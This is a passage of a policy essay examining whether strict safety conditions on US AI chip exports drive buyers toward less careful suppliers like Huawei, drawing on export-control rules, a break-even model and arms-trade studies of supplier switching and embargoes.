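# Do strict safety conditions on AI exports push partners toward less careful suppliers?

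## The claim that conditions on AI exports backfire

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and services its companies may sell abroad, to whom and on what terms. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit sales of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and the licences. Nvidia, an American company, is by far the leading supplier of these chips and has customers worldwide, so the rules affect friendly governments as well as China, their main target.

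A condition here is a duty that a buyer must accept to get the product, such as an inspection, a security standard, or a limit on use or resale. The backfire claim is that such conditions make the world less safe because buyers who dislike them turn to suppliers with weaker safeguards. Critics who make this claim about AI usually have in mind Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend chips. Officials have heard the same warning about weapons and nuclear reactors for decades, long enough for buyers in those trades to have switched suppliers if they were going to.

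### What the United States sells, and on what terms

Chips are the simplest case, because a limit on their use can still apply after they are resold. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for American AI chips going into any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule applies to later owners too, and to owners who bought the chips for another purpose and then changed plans. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips by their published specifications.

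For data centres, the condition can be a security standard. Under a scheme that BIS opened in 2024, a foreign data centre that meets strict physical and cybersecurity requirements in advance can receive American chips under one general authorisation, so its suppliers don't need many separate licences, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The host government must also assure Washington that the technology will be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

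Export conditions are harder to apply to cloud services, because the customer rents computing power and no chip changes hands. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. According to Wise, a lawyer, BIS did not then regard cloud computing as an export, but the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to pass a bill that would change this. The November rule covers cloud services indirectly, through the chips they run on. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users.

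A developer can also sell access to a model while keeping it on its own computers. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. A developer can instead hand over a model's weights, the trained parameters a user needs to run it independently. The law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) that in January 2025 BIS put a control on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The November 2026 rule removed that control. A condition on weights can work only while they stay private, because once a developer publishes them, as the main Chinese developers do, there is no sale to attach the condition to.

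Most of these conditions are imposed through export licences. BIS can refuse a licence, approve it with conditions, or take so long to decide that the buyer gives up, which loses the sale without securing any safeguard. BIS can also change how it treats a particular chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200 exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with conditions.

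Buyers can respond by switching, which means buying from a rival what they would otherwise have bought from the first supplier, or by diversifying, which means adding a rival while still buying from the first.

### Who makes the claim, and about whom

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, makes the fullest case about foreign buyers in the Washington Examiner's *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026). He argues that slow licensing and uncertain access lead governments to reconsider what they buy, and that an alternative can meet their immediate needs without matching Nvidia. Once the first system is installed, local workers are trained on the new supplier's products, and maintenance contracts and political ties follow, all of which make the next sale easier. Huawei entered much of the developing world's telephone networks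 this way. Stout's example is Huawei's offer of AI chips to Egypt, although he concedes that this one bid proves little about export controls as a whole.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in spring 2025 against the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to cap chip sales to about 120 countries. The government never enforced the rule. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* warned that shifting rules push international customers toward Chinese suppliers. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) repeats the analyst Timothy B. Lee's prediction that countries in the rule's middle tier would eventually buy Chinese chips rather than put up with the paperwork, and it opposes new chip controls on third countries.

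Together, these points make a serious argument. A condition burdens the buyer now and gives it reason to think the terms may change again. A good-enough alternative exists, or soon will. Each buyer who switches helps fund improvements to it, which makes switching easier for the next buyer. The supplier who set the condition loses the sale and any influence over how the buyer uses AI.

The published versions of this claim mostly leave out safety, though. ITIF and Brookings are worried about American market share and technological leadership. Those may matter for safety in the long run, but a lost sale is not itself a harm that inspections and security standards are meant to prevent. Stout comes closer to a safety concern, since the package Huawei offered Egypt includes surveillance tools.

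Some of the people and institutions arguing that conditions on AI exports backfire stand to gain from the argument, or have donors who do. Nvidia took a charge of about $5.5 billion in 2025 when the US government stopped it from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the question was how Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In his prepared statement, Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to companies that diverted its chips to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). ITIF has corporate supporters. Brookings discloses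 that it receives unrestricted funds from Google, which designs its own AI chips, and says that donations do not influence its findings. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence from buyers rather than sellers.

Much of the evidence in this debate concerns the refusal of chips and other technology to China. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) follows Huawei after the United States cut it off from American suppliers in 2019. ITIF estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, while Huawei built its own operating system and raised its share of the world market for telecoms equipment from 29 to 31 per cent. But the same study shows Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments falling from 20 per cent to almost nothing, then recovering only to 4, so the evidence is more mixed than the title suggests.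 Castro's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* all argue that refusing chips or chipmaking tools to China has sped up China's own industry.

They may well be right about China, but it doesn't follow that Malaysia or Brazil will drop Nvidia over a security standard. China's government wants a domestic chip industry and can tell its companies to buy from it. According to Brookings, when the US agreed to the sale of H200s to ten Chinese companies, the Chinese authorities blocked the purchases, and Nvidia had not sold one by mid-May 2026. Few partner governments are in that position, since most are choosing between two foreign suppliers. However, Brookings also describes a Chinese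 motive that partners could share. The US allowed H20 sales, stopped them in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and Chinese officials seem to have concluded that they could not base their plans on American permission. Partners could reach the same conclusion if American rules kept changing, but a strict condition that stayed the same would not give them that reason to switch suppliers.

### The reply from defenders of controls

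The most detailed reply is that buyers have no alternative supplier. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei in December 2025. McGuire estimated that the best American chips had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best, and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Huawei cannot make up for this by producing more chips. McGuire calculated that, even on assumptions well above public estimates of its output, Huawei would make about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. Because China itself is short of chips, McGuire thought it unlikely that Beijing would spare many for export. McGuire also found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

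McGuire and Stout disagree about whether refusing to sell American chips to China raises or lowers Huawei's foreign sales. Stout thinks the refusal gave Huawei the domestic base from which it now sells abroad. McGuire argues that it keeps Huawei's chips scarce and therefore in China, and that selling H200s to China would free Ascend chips for export. If Huawei's foreign sales rose without any rise in China's access to American chips, that would support Stout's view.

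McGuire's totals show that Huawei could not supply the whole world, but they don't rule out sales to a small buyer. On McGuire's middle estimate, Huawei would make a million AI chips in 2026, so a government's order for 2,000 would take only 0.2 per cent of them. Whether a small buyer has a substitute depends on how Beijing allocates these scarce chips, and it may use some to gain influence.

Other defenders focus on what the controls protect. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June 2026 that computing power is China's principal chokepoint in AI, and that the advantage lasts only if American and allied policy preserves it. On this view, an unconditional sale to a partner is also risky, because the chips or their use may pass to China. Alan Estevez headed BIS when it issued the 2025 rule, so he was defending his own bureau's work when he said in a BIS statement that the rule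 would ensure "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the rule as a bargain in which buyers willing to accept safety and security measures get access to the best models and large clusters of chips. Whether the bargain is a good one depends on how many buyers accept it.

### Four links

For the backfire claim to hold in a particular case, four things have to be true:

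1. The condition is a real burden on the buyer.
2. A substitute exists, meaning a rival product that meets enough of the buyer's need to be a real choice.
3. The buyer switches because of the condition.
4. The result is less safe than an unconditional sale would have been.

The burden depends on the buyer. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that it could "snuff out" South-east Asia's data-centre boom. But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) noted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company in Johor therefore has to file reports, while a local competitor may have to wait for a licence. The local company must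 also check who owns its customers, because the rule demands "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

It is harder to show that a buyer left because of the condition. Suppose a government buys Huawei chips a year after Washington tightens its terms. Huawei may have been cheaper or offered a loan that no American company could match. The American licence may have been delayed. The government may have wanted closer relations with Beijing for reasons unrelated to computing. Dropping the condition would not have kept the sale in any of these cases. Stout's own account relies on delay and on Huawei's bundle of finance and support. The article's remedies are faster, more predictable licensing and better American financing, which Washington could adopt without relaxing any safeguards.

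Diversification is the easiest of these to mistake for switching. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that the country would accept an American condition under which chips that US companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. He said it would not accept any condition that kept Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Anwar did not expect the American condition to cause trouble, "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries. The condition concerns factories rather than purchases of AI chips, but it shows how the mistake could arise. Someone who later counted new Chinese plants in Malaysia might take them for a reaction to American terms, even though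 the government had accepted those terms and had always meant to keep both partners. Okun and Viterale (2026), in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, write that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried for some time to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology worlds.

Better evidence would separate the effect of safety conditions from other causes. A researcher could look for a buyer who had two offers of similar price and timing and rejected one over its terms, or compare buyers who faced a safety condition with similar buyers who did not. Records of what officials told each other while deciding would be much more useful than their statements to the press.

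A threat to switch is weak evidence that a buyer will leave, because a buyer can easily make one without meaning it and may win easier terms by doing so. If ten of a hundred buyers would really leave, but all hundred threaten to, the chance that any given buyer will go is still one in ten. A threat is more informative when the buyer has already committed money or work to the switch, for instance by paying a deposit to the rival or starting to rewrite its software for the rival's chips. A polite answer is not much better evidence. Singapore's government responded to the November rule by saying that it was engaging US authorities to review the details, as Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, but it might have said the same if it had been privately seeking prices for Ascend chips.

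Critics and defenders most often use different baselines for the last link, about safety. To show that conditions backfire, critics need to compare a Huawei sale with an American sale without conditions, which defenders point out has risks of its own. It is not enough to show that a Huawei sale is worse than an American sale with conditions, which hardly anyone in the debate disputes.

### How much switching would be too much

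Some switching is compatible with a condition doing good overall, and a small calculation shows how much. Let R0 be the expected harm per buyer from an unconditional sale, Rc the expected harm from a conditional sale, and Ra the expected harm when the buyer takes the rival's product instead. Let p be the share of buyers who switch because of the condition. Without the condition the average harm is R0. With it, the average is (1 − p)Rc + pRa. The condition does worse if the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

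p(Ra − R0) > (1 − p)(R0 − Rc)

On the left is the harm added by the buyers who leave, and on the right the harm avoided among those who stay. When the two sides are equal, p is the break-even share:

p = (R0 − Rc) / (Ra − Rc)

Buyers who would have chosen the rival anyway do not enter into it, since the condition changed nothing for them.

In an invented example, R0 = 10, Rc = 6 and Ra = 14. The condition saves 4 units of harm for each buyer who stays and adds 4 for each who leaves, so the break-even share of departures is one half. If the rival's sale is much worse, with Ra = 22, each departure adds 12 units and the break-even share falls to one quarter. On Stout's argument about momentum, Ra could be 22 because a sale to Huawei does 14 units of harm directly and another 8 by making later departures easier. A critic who can establish those 8 units halves the share of buyers who must leave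 before the condition backfires.

If a supplier refuses to sell, buyers who do not switch go without, so Rc becomes zero (counting only harm from the product itself). With Ra = 14, the break-even share then rises to 10/14, or about 71 per cent. A refusal can therefore still reduce harm at a higher rate of switching than a condition can. But refusals usually also cause more switching, because a buyer who objects to a condition such as an inspection can still accept it. Switching rates after refusals, which make up a good part of the older evidence from the arms trade, are therefore a poor direct estimate of p for conditions.

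All of this assumes that Ra is larger than R0, which may not be true. Harm depends on what a product can do and on how careful its seller is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rival's system has a fifth of the computing power and is twice as likely to be misused, and that harm rises in proportion to power. Then Ra is 10 × 1/5 × 2 = 4, which is below both R0 and Rc. If every buyer switched, the world would be safer on this measure, however much business American companies lost.

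The answer also depends on which harm the condition is meant to prevent. BIS (2026) says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on "sensitive American technology". A buyer that fills its data centres with Ascend chips has no American computing power to pass on to Chinese companies, and if McGuire is right about scarcity, each chip that Huawei exports is one fewer for developers in China. But a surveillance system that recognises faces for a city's police needs far fewer chips than training a leading model does, so a weaker product from a supplier that doesn't ask how it will be used could easily put Ra above R0.

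## Statistical evidence on arms buyers

A break-even share is useful only when compared with an estimate of how many buyers actually leave, and the arms trade has the longest record for making that estimate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) keeps a public database of transfers of major arms, such as aircraft, ships and missiles, since 1950. Researchers have used this and similar data to work out how often importers change suppliers, but they have had much less success in explaining why.

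### How often buyers change supplier

Many scholars consider it dangerous for a state to depend on a single arms supplier, because the supplier can threaten to stop deliveries. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, studied nine states involved in Cold War rivalries and hypothesised that this threat restrains buyers. A state that could lose its shipments during a regional crisis should be slower to start one. By the same reasoning, the most dependent buyers should be the most eager to find a second supplier.

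In *Decision-Making in the Arms of a Dependent Relationship* (2020), Richard Johnson tested that expectation using changes in the suppliers of major weapon systems between 1955 and 2007. Johnson had two reasons to doubt it. A supplier that uses its leverage damages its relationship with that customer and puts off others, so a dependent buyer may reasonably expect the supplier never to threaten it. And because an arms sale signals political support, heavy dependence may just mean that the two governments get on well.

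A change of supplier either happens or it doesn't, so Johnson used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In its simplest form the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × dependence + other factors

Here p is the probability that the importer changes supplier, and the other factors include the importer's own military capability. Unlike a straight line, the formula keeps p between 0 and 1. It also allows the same rise in dependence to change p more for some buyers than for others. For example, doubling the odds of a change raises p from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent for one buyer, and from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent for another.

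Johnson found that the effect of dependence differed by type of exporter and type of weapon. For self-propelled guns and support helicopters, dependence made no substantive difference to the chance of a change. Exporters' motives are one reason to expect such differences. Johnson points out that producers whose own forces rarely fight have a commercial reason not to interfere with their customers, since a customer's success in battle advertises the product.

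Johnson could measure dependence only on whole weapon systems, because there were no data on spare parts and ammunition. This gap is serious because a supplier can ground aircraft it delivered years ago by withholding parts. Even so, the study gives critics of AI export conditions little support for assuming that heavy reliance on an American supplier makes a buyer likely to leave.

In *Sourcing Air Supremacy*, Rounds (2019) examined 294 fighter jet cases after 1991 and found that the buyer changed source in 22 of them, or 7.5 per cent. Rounds counted any departure from the buyer's existing arrangement at the moment of transfer as a change, and recorded separately whether the new supplier belonged to a different political bloc. The second measure fits the backfire claim better, because a buyer who switches from American to French jets has not obviously chosen a less careful supplier.

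Rounds attributes about two thirds of the changes to politics and security and about a third to the capabilities of the aircraft on offer. In eight of the 22 changes, the buyer faced a serious threat and could not count on its supplier to keep delivering. The main example is Egypt, which bought MiG-29Ms from Russia and Rafales from France in 2015, when American supply was in doubt. Only the Russian purchase took it outside the Western bloc. Another eight changes came from buyers whose fleets no longer matched their alliances. Poland, for example, also changed blocs, toward the United States, when it moved from Soviet designs to the American F-16 in 2003.

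The eight buyers with a high threat and unreliable supply make up 2.7 per cent of Rounds's 294 cases. This figure is not directly comparable with a break-even share of a quarter or a half, because most of the 294 buyers presumably faced no new refusal or condition. If only 30 did, and all eight changes were among them, the rate for affected buyers would be 27 per cent.

Rounds's scheme also implies that a buyer that relies on its supplier for protection should keep buying from it even when deliveries are uncertain, because by leaving it would lose that protection as well as the aircraft. Fighter jets are probably among the harder products to switch suppliers for in any case, because an air force that switches has to retrain its pilots and mechanics and stock a second set of parts.

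Many of the buyers who look for a new supplier also keep the old one. In *The Case Against Arms Embargos, Even for Saudi Arabia*, published in War on the Rocks, Rounds writes that Indonesia turned to Russia to "overcome the effects" of American restrictions and kept buying Russian arms after Washington lifted its embargo in 2005. Indonesia agreed to buy 11 Russian Su-35s even though the United States had agreed in 2012 to provide 24 F-16s. Rounds takes this as proof that the embargo did lasting strategic damage. It is a good example of a buyer diversifying after a refusal, although an agreement to buy is weaker evidence than a delivery. A reply in the same publication argued that partners such as Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have long wanted several suppliers and will continue to want them "irrespective of how reliable the United States is". If that is right, some of the purchases that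 Rounds blames on embargoes would have happened without them.

Market share figures can't settle the dispute, because a supplier's share can fall while its sales grow. The American share of arms imports by European NATO members fell from 64 to 58 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to Defence24's *Europe reduces reliance on the US arms imports*. But European imports grew by more than 140 per cent compared with the previous five years. Even if the United States had supplied everything Europe imported in the earlier period, supplying 58 per cent of 2.4 times as much would have raised its sales by 39 per cent. American sales to Europe therefore almost certainly grew.

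### What a change of government does to orders

If arms relationships were fragile, they would probably break when a new government took office. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, tested whether they do, using data on leaders and arms orders from 1950 to 2022. New leaders tend to leave alliances, change how their countries vote at the United Nations and trade with different partners. Mehrl expected existing suppliers to become wary of a leader whose intentions they didn't know, and orders placed with them to fall.

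Each observation is one supplier, one importer and one year, and Mehrl included only suppliers from whom the importer had ordered in the recent past. For Myanmar in 2022, this reduces 188 possible suppliers to eleven. The outcome is whether the importer placed at least one order with that supplier that year. Mehrl used orders rather than deliveries because a new leader may receive weapons that the previous one ordered. The fullest models compare each pair of countries with itself over time, remove the effects of shocks to the whole trade, such as the end of the Cold War, and control for wealth, military spending, armed conflict and alliances. Unlike Johnson, Mehrl used ordinary linear regression. When the suspected cause is also a yes-or-no variable, this amounts to comparing two averages, so the shape of the curve that the model assumes doesn't matter.

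A new leader alone had no detectable effect in any of the four main models. A change of the whole ruling coalition had a detectable effect in only one, where it lowered the chance of an order by 1.5 percentage points. Mehrl calls this negligible because it equals 3.4 per cent of the outcome's standard deviation. Since the outcome is yes-or-no, that ratio implies that a past supplier had roughly a one-in-four chance of an order in an ordinary year, so the fall is about 6 per cent of the usual chance. Mehrl found similar results for autocracies, for dictatorships built around one person, and for each importer's largest supplier.

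This is good evidence that arms relationships survive political upheaval, and a buyer that keeps its supplier after a change of regime may well keep it after a new inspection clause. But the design would miss some of what the backfire claim predicts. An importer that cut its orders from ten a year to one would still count as ordering. An importer that kept its old supplier and added China would look stable, because a new supplier isn't in the sample until it has sold something.

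The average also obscures cases in which the careful sellers left. After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, its weapons came from Russia, China and Singapore, with smaller amounts from India and Thailand, according to a UN report that Mehrl cites. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had taken orders or delivered weapons in the five years before the coup, but neither the UN report nor SIPRI's register shows them supplying the junta since. The army was left buying from the countries still willing to sell, although, as far as the data show, the generals did not choose to drop the other suppliers.

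### Whether another seller steps in

Strict conditions can push buyers toward less careful suppliers only if some major exporter is still willing to sell to them. Arms embargoes are the best place to test this because they are public, dated and numerous. SIPRI counts 14 United Nations and 22 European Union arms embargoes in force during 2025.

In a 2013 study of whether exporters honour the arms embargoes they sign up to, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson matched 22 leading suppliers with 189 possible importers from 1981 to 2004. She recorded, for each pair and year, whether the supplier was bound by an embargo and whether it sold any arms. Other things being equal, an embargo lowered the chance of a trade in small arms by an average of 6.4 percentage points. About 33 per cent of pairs without an embargo traded small arms in a given year. Embargoes also reduced sales of major weapons,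 although their effect weakened somewhat after 2001. Exporters held back these sales even though they faced no formal penalty for violating an embargo.

Moore (2010), in *Arming the Embargoed*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that exporting states have systematically violated nearly every international arms embargo. Both conclusions can be right, because an embargo can reduce arms sales by most of its members while a few keep selling. Moore found that violations were more likely and larger where the two countries had similar alliances and where one depended on the other for arms, and concluded that exporters break embargoes more for political reasons than for money. A buyer's chance of finding another seller therefore depends a good deal on its political ties to other exporters.

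Neither result is much evidence about sellers that never joined the embargo. Erickson studied exporters bound by their own commitments, and a Russian or Chinese company filling an order that Washington had refused would usually not be breaking any. To account for such sellers, we need to look at the embargoed state's imports from all suppliers. *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?* (Klomp 2025) pooled more than 150 estimates from earlier studies and found a real but weak average effect. Comprehensive, mandatory embargoes imposed by several senders were much more effective, cutting imports of major weapons substantially, especially in the first year. This pattern would be expected if buyers need time to find another source, but it could also mean that enforcement slackens.

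Studies of different types of weapons disagree about whether embargoes shift trade to neighbouring countries. *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2021) estimated that embargoes reduced small-arms imports by 33 per cent, and found no sign that the weapons were going through neighbouring countries instead. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) found that imports of major weapons rose in the countries around an embargoed state at war, which is consistent with exporters moving their sales to those countries. It had no direct evidence that the weapons then crossed the border. Controls on AI chips also face the problem of access through other countries, as the Shanghai start-up's remote use of Blackwell chips in Indonesia shows.

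*The Unintended Consequences of Arms Embargoes* (Kuo and Spindel, 2022) provides the most support for the claim that restrictions backfire. Using new data on where weapons were made, they argue that UN and EU embargoes rarely prevent a state from getting conventional weapons, and that embargoes are "one of the few events" that push states to switch suppliers. Middlemen who sell arms but don't make them are crucial to getting round the restrictions. If buyers rarely switch suppliers except after an embargo, then restrictions can end even supply relationships that are usually stable.

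An embargo is a refusal to sell, and the buyer can keep its supplier only by changing the policy that provoked the embargo, which may mean ending a war. Kuo and Spindel's finding is therefore good evidence that buyers who are cut off look elsewhere, but only indirect evidence about buyers who are offered the goods with conditions.

A second seller also may not always make things worse. Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, propose that a government weakened by an embargo may fall back on repressing civilians, and that access to other suppliers may reduce this effect. If they are right, refusing to sell itself causes harm, which the break-even calculation for refusals omitted because it counted only harm from the product. This effect has no obvious parallel for a data centre that goes without chips, but the study illustrates why the fourth link, from switching suppliers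 to a less safe result, needs its own evidence.

### What a dominant seller can do

A single government's restrictions should work better when it controls more of the market. Jonathan Caverley, a political scientist who writes on the arms trade, has argued for years that the United States should use its position this way, including in "The U.S. Should Head an Arms Cartel" (*Wall Street Journal*, March 2023). When many sellers compete, a refused order mostly goes to another supplier. When one seller dominates, the buyer may have no alternative, or only a worse weapon at a higher price. The dominant seller can therefore withstand losing some sales, because its customers can't easily leave.

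Recent changes in the arms market strengthen this argument. SIPRI put the American share of world exports of major arms at 43 per cent in 2020–24. Russia's exports fell by 64 per cent from the previous five years, and France overtook it as the second-largest exporter. Russian sellers were therefore less able to take over American sales than they had been a few years earlier.

An overall share can mislead, though, because the number of sellers varies by weapon, from very few for stealth fighters to dozens for rifles. Studies of the arms trade as a whole found that it spread among more suppliers after the early Cold War, and some found the same for fighters. Rounds attributes the finding on fighters to how those studies treated second-hand transfers, and with different coding finds that the fighter trade stayed concentrated in a few producers. How far the United States can restrict exports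 without losing buyers will differ from product to product.

By this standard, American sellers are in a stronger position in AI chips than in weapons, if McGuire is right about how little Huawei can make. Caverley's reasoning would then support strict conditions on chips, at least while Huawei lags. But a cartel works only if every member keeps to the conditions. Britain, France and Germany each have a defence industry to protect and may prefer to make the sale, and a buyer turned down by Washington needs only one of them to do so.

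### How selection distorts the estimates

Nobody seems to have directly measured how a safety or human-rights condition affects a buyer's later purchases. Most of the quantitative work since 2023 is about embargoes, as with Klomp's pooled estimates, or about something other than purchases. Johnson and Willardson's earlier *Human Rights and Democratic Arms Transfers* studied sellers, comparing democratic suppliers' promises on human rights with what they sold. In 2023, the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* called for quantitative study of what buyers do after a supplier cuts them off.

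Even with better records, researchers would face the problem that suppliers choose whom to restrict, and suppliers have good reason to spare customers they could lose. *Targeting profits* (Klomp 2024) found that the revenues of large defence companies drop significantly after an arms embargo, so these companies can be expected to lobby against restrictions on valuable buyers. Mehrl similarly suggests that suppliers may have continued selling weapons to new leaders to keep their influence. If so, the stability in Mehrl's data partly reflects suppliers' willingness to accommodate buyers, and is weaker evidence of what buyers would do if suppliers became strict.

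A hypothetical example shows the direction in which this skews the results. A supplier has 100 buyers, of whom 80 are settled customers and 20 are already considering other suppliers.

| Type of buyer | Number | Share who leave without the condition | Share who leave with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 80 | 2% | 5% |
| Looking around | 20 | 20% | 60% |

If the supplier imposed the condition on all 100 buyers, 16 would leave, against an expected 5.6 with no condition. The true effect of a universal condition is therefore to drive away another 10.4 per cent of buyers, which is the figure to compare with the break-even share. But suppose the supplier guesses correctly which buyers are settled and imposes the condition only on those 80. Four of them leave (5 per cent), and so do four of the other 20 (20 per cent). A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that conditions go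 with less switching, by 15 percentage points.

When suppliers avoid restricting buyers they expect to lose, the data therefore understate how many buyers would leave if the conditions applied to all. This error matters most for a government that plans to extend its conditions to new buyers. A government that keeps choosing whom to restrict as carefully as before can rely on past experience with similar buyers. In the example, it would lose only an extra 3 per cent of the settled buyers.

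Buyers that never ask Washington for arms cause a further error in the same direction. If a government expects Washington to demand inspections and makes its first purchase from Beijing instead, there is no American refusal or change of supplier to count. A study that begins with existing customers, as Mehrl's does, leaves such a government out.

Selection probably works the other way for embargoes. Governments tend to embargo states they have fallen out with, and those states may already have been moving toward another supplier. The quarrel then causes both the embargo and the new purchases, and a study that overlooks it will overstate the embargo's effect. This is a reason for caution about the link Kuo and Spindel draw between embargoes and switching suppliers. Rounds similarly lists Indonesia, Egypt and Kuwait as bargaining failures and asks whether selection might explain such failures.

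Studies of leverage have a similar problem. *Arms as Influence* (1994) examined 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to make recipients comply with American wishes, and considered sixteen factors that might determine whether an attempt succeeded. Officials presumably skipped many attempts they thought hopeless, so the success rate among the attempts they made would overstate how often the same thing would work if they tried it on everyone.

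Studying a restriction that a supplier imposed on many buyers at once, regardless of how it expected each to respond, is one way to avoid these problems. President Jimmy Carter's policy of arms restraint comes fairly close. In 1977 his administration capped the dollar value of government-to-government arms sales to non-allied countries, and the policy lasted until Ronald Reagan's administration replaced it in 1981. If the backfire claim is right, other exporters should have gained the sales that the United States gave up.

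World arms sales totals from the Carter years can't show whether buyers turned to other suppliers. Higher oil prices had given several large arms buyers far more to spend, so Soviet or French sales could have grown without taking anything from the United States. Carter's ceiling on US arms sales exempted allies. And because it applied to a total, officials could refuse one country, approve another and report the same sum, so the total doesn't reveal which buyers went elsewhere. The policy also limited the amount sold rather than attaching conditions to sales, so even a clear result would mostly have been evidence about the effects of refusals.

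A list of the requests a government turned down, with what each buyer did next, would help, but there appears to be no reliable public count of refused requests that another seller went on to fill, for Carter's years or since. Published numbers of rejected licences are not enough, because they miss the many buyers who learn informally that they would be refused and never apply. A refused buyer may also get a different weapon from another seller three years later, and whether that fills the original request is a matter of judgement. European Union governments notify one another when they refuse an arms export licence, and a member that wants to approve essentially the same sale has to consult the one that refused. But that system covers only EU members, not the less careful suppliers that worry critics of AI export conditions.

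## Peru, Pakistan and Turkey after American arms refusals

There may be no full list of refused arms requests, but the records for a few buyers are good enough to trace what they asked for, how Washington answered and what they bought instead. Peru lost access to one kind of aircraft, while Pakistan twice lost access to almost all American arms. Turkey was under a general arms embargo in the 1970s and lost access to one fighter programme in 2019.

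The Stimson Center used Pakistan and Turkey as the two case studies in its 2023 brief on whether refused buyers go elsewhere. Its researchers wrote in Defense One (2023) that they were responding to an argument the Trump administration made in 2019, when lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The brief doesn't cover Peru, which fits its conclusions less well.

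### Peru

Peru had more than one supplier before the dispute. In the 1950s it ordered twelve Sabre fighters from the United States and twenty Hunters from Britain, which sold its jets for less and on longer credit, according to Time's *The Hemisphere*.

In 1963, the Kennedy administration refused several South American governments' requests for new American fighter aircraft because it wanted them to spend their money on development and on light weapons for fighting guerrillas. Barreto Velázquez (2020) describes what followed in *La perversión de la ayuda estadounidense*. In 1965 Washington sold Argentina A-4 Skyhawks, subsonic attack aircraft, hoping to stop the generals there from overthrowing the president, but they overthrew him anyway. Chile then looked for British jets, and Peru said it wanted supersonic ones. President Lyndon Johnson offered Peru used Sabres, the type it had ordered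 a decade earlier. Peru turned them down and asked for the F-5, a light American supersonic fighter.

At a summit in Uruguay in April 1967, Johnson failed to persuade Latin American leaders to promise not to buy supersonic aircraft. He then barred the F-5's manufacturer from selling it in the region and asked allies not to sell similar jets there. Britain reluctantly agreed, but France did not. In May Peru agreed to buy twelve French Mirage 5s, which fly at about twice the speed of sound, and the two governments formalised the $28 million sale in October.

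By then American officials were trying to undo the deal. In September the ambassador in Lima urged Washington to make a firm offer of F-5s, while admitting that Peru had probably already made a large down payment to the French (US State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Peru to the Department of State*, 1967). The Johnson administration offered the F-5s, with a $40 million loan if Peru cancelled the Mirages. Peru refused. The Mirages arrived in mid-1968, and Washington withheld $37.5 million in loans.

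The best evidence on Peru's reasons is a secret CIA staff note, *Some Perspective on Latin American Arms Purchases* (1967). According to the note, Washington had told Peru not to expect F-5s for at least two years. Peru then contracted for early delivery of the Mirages, even though they cost somewhat more and the US had threatened to cut aid to Peru. The American response was therefore closer to a long delay than a flat refusal. The analysts also noticed that Washington was promptly supplying other countries with equipment for which it told Latin Americans to wait two or three years.

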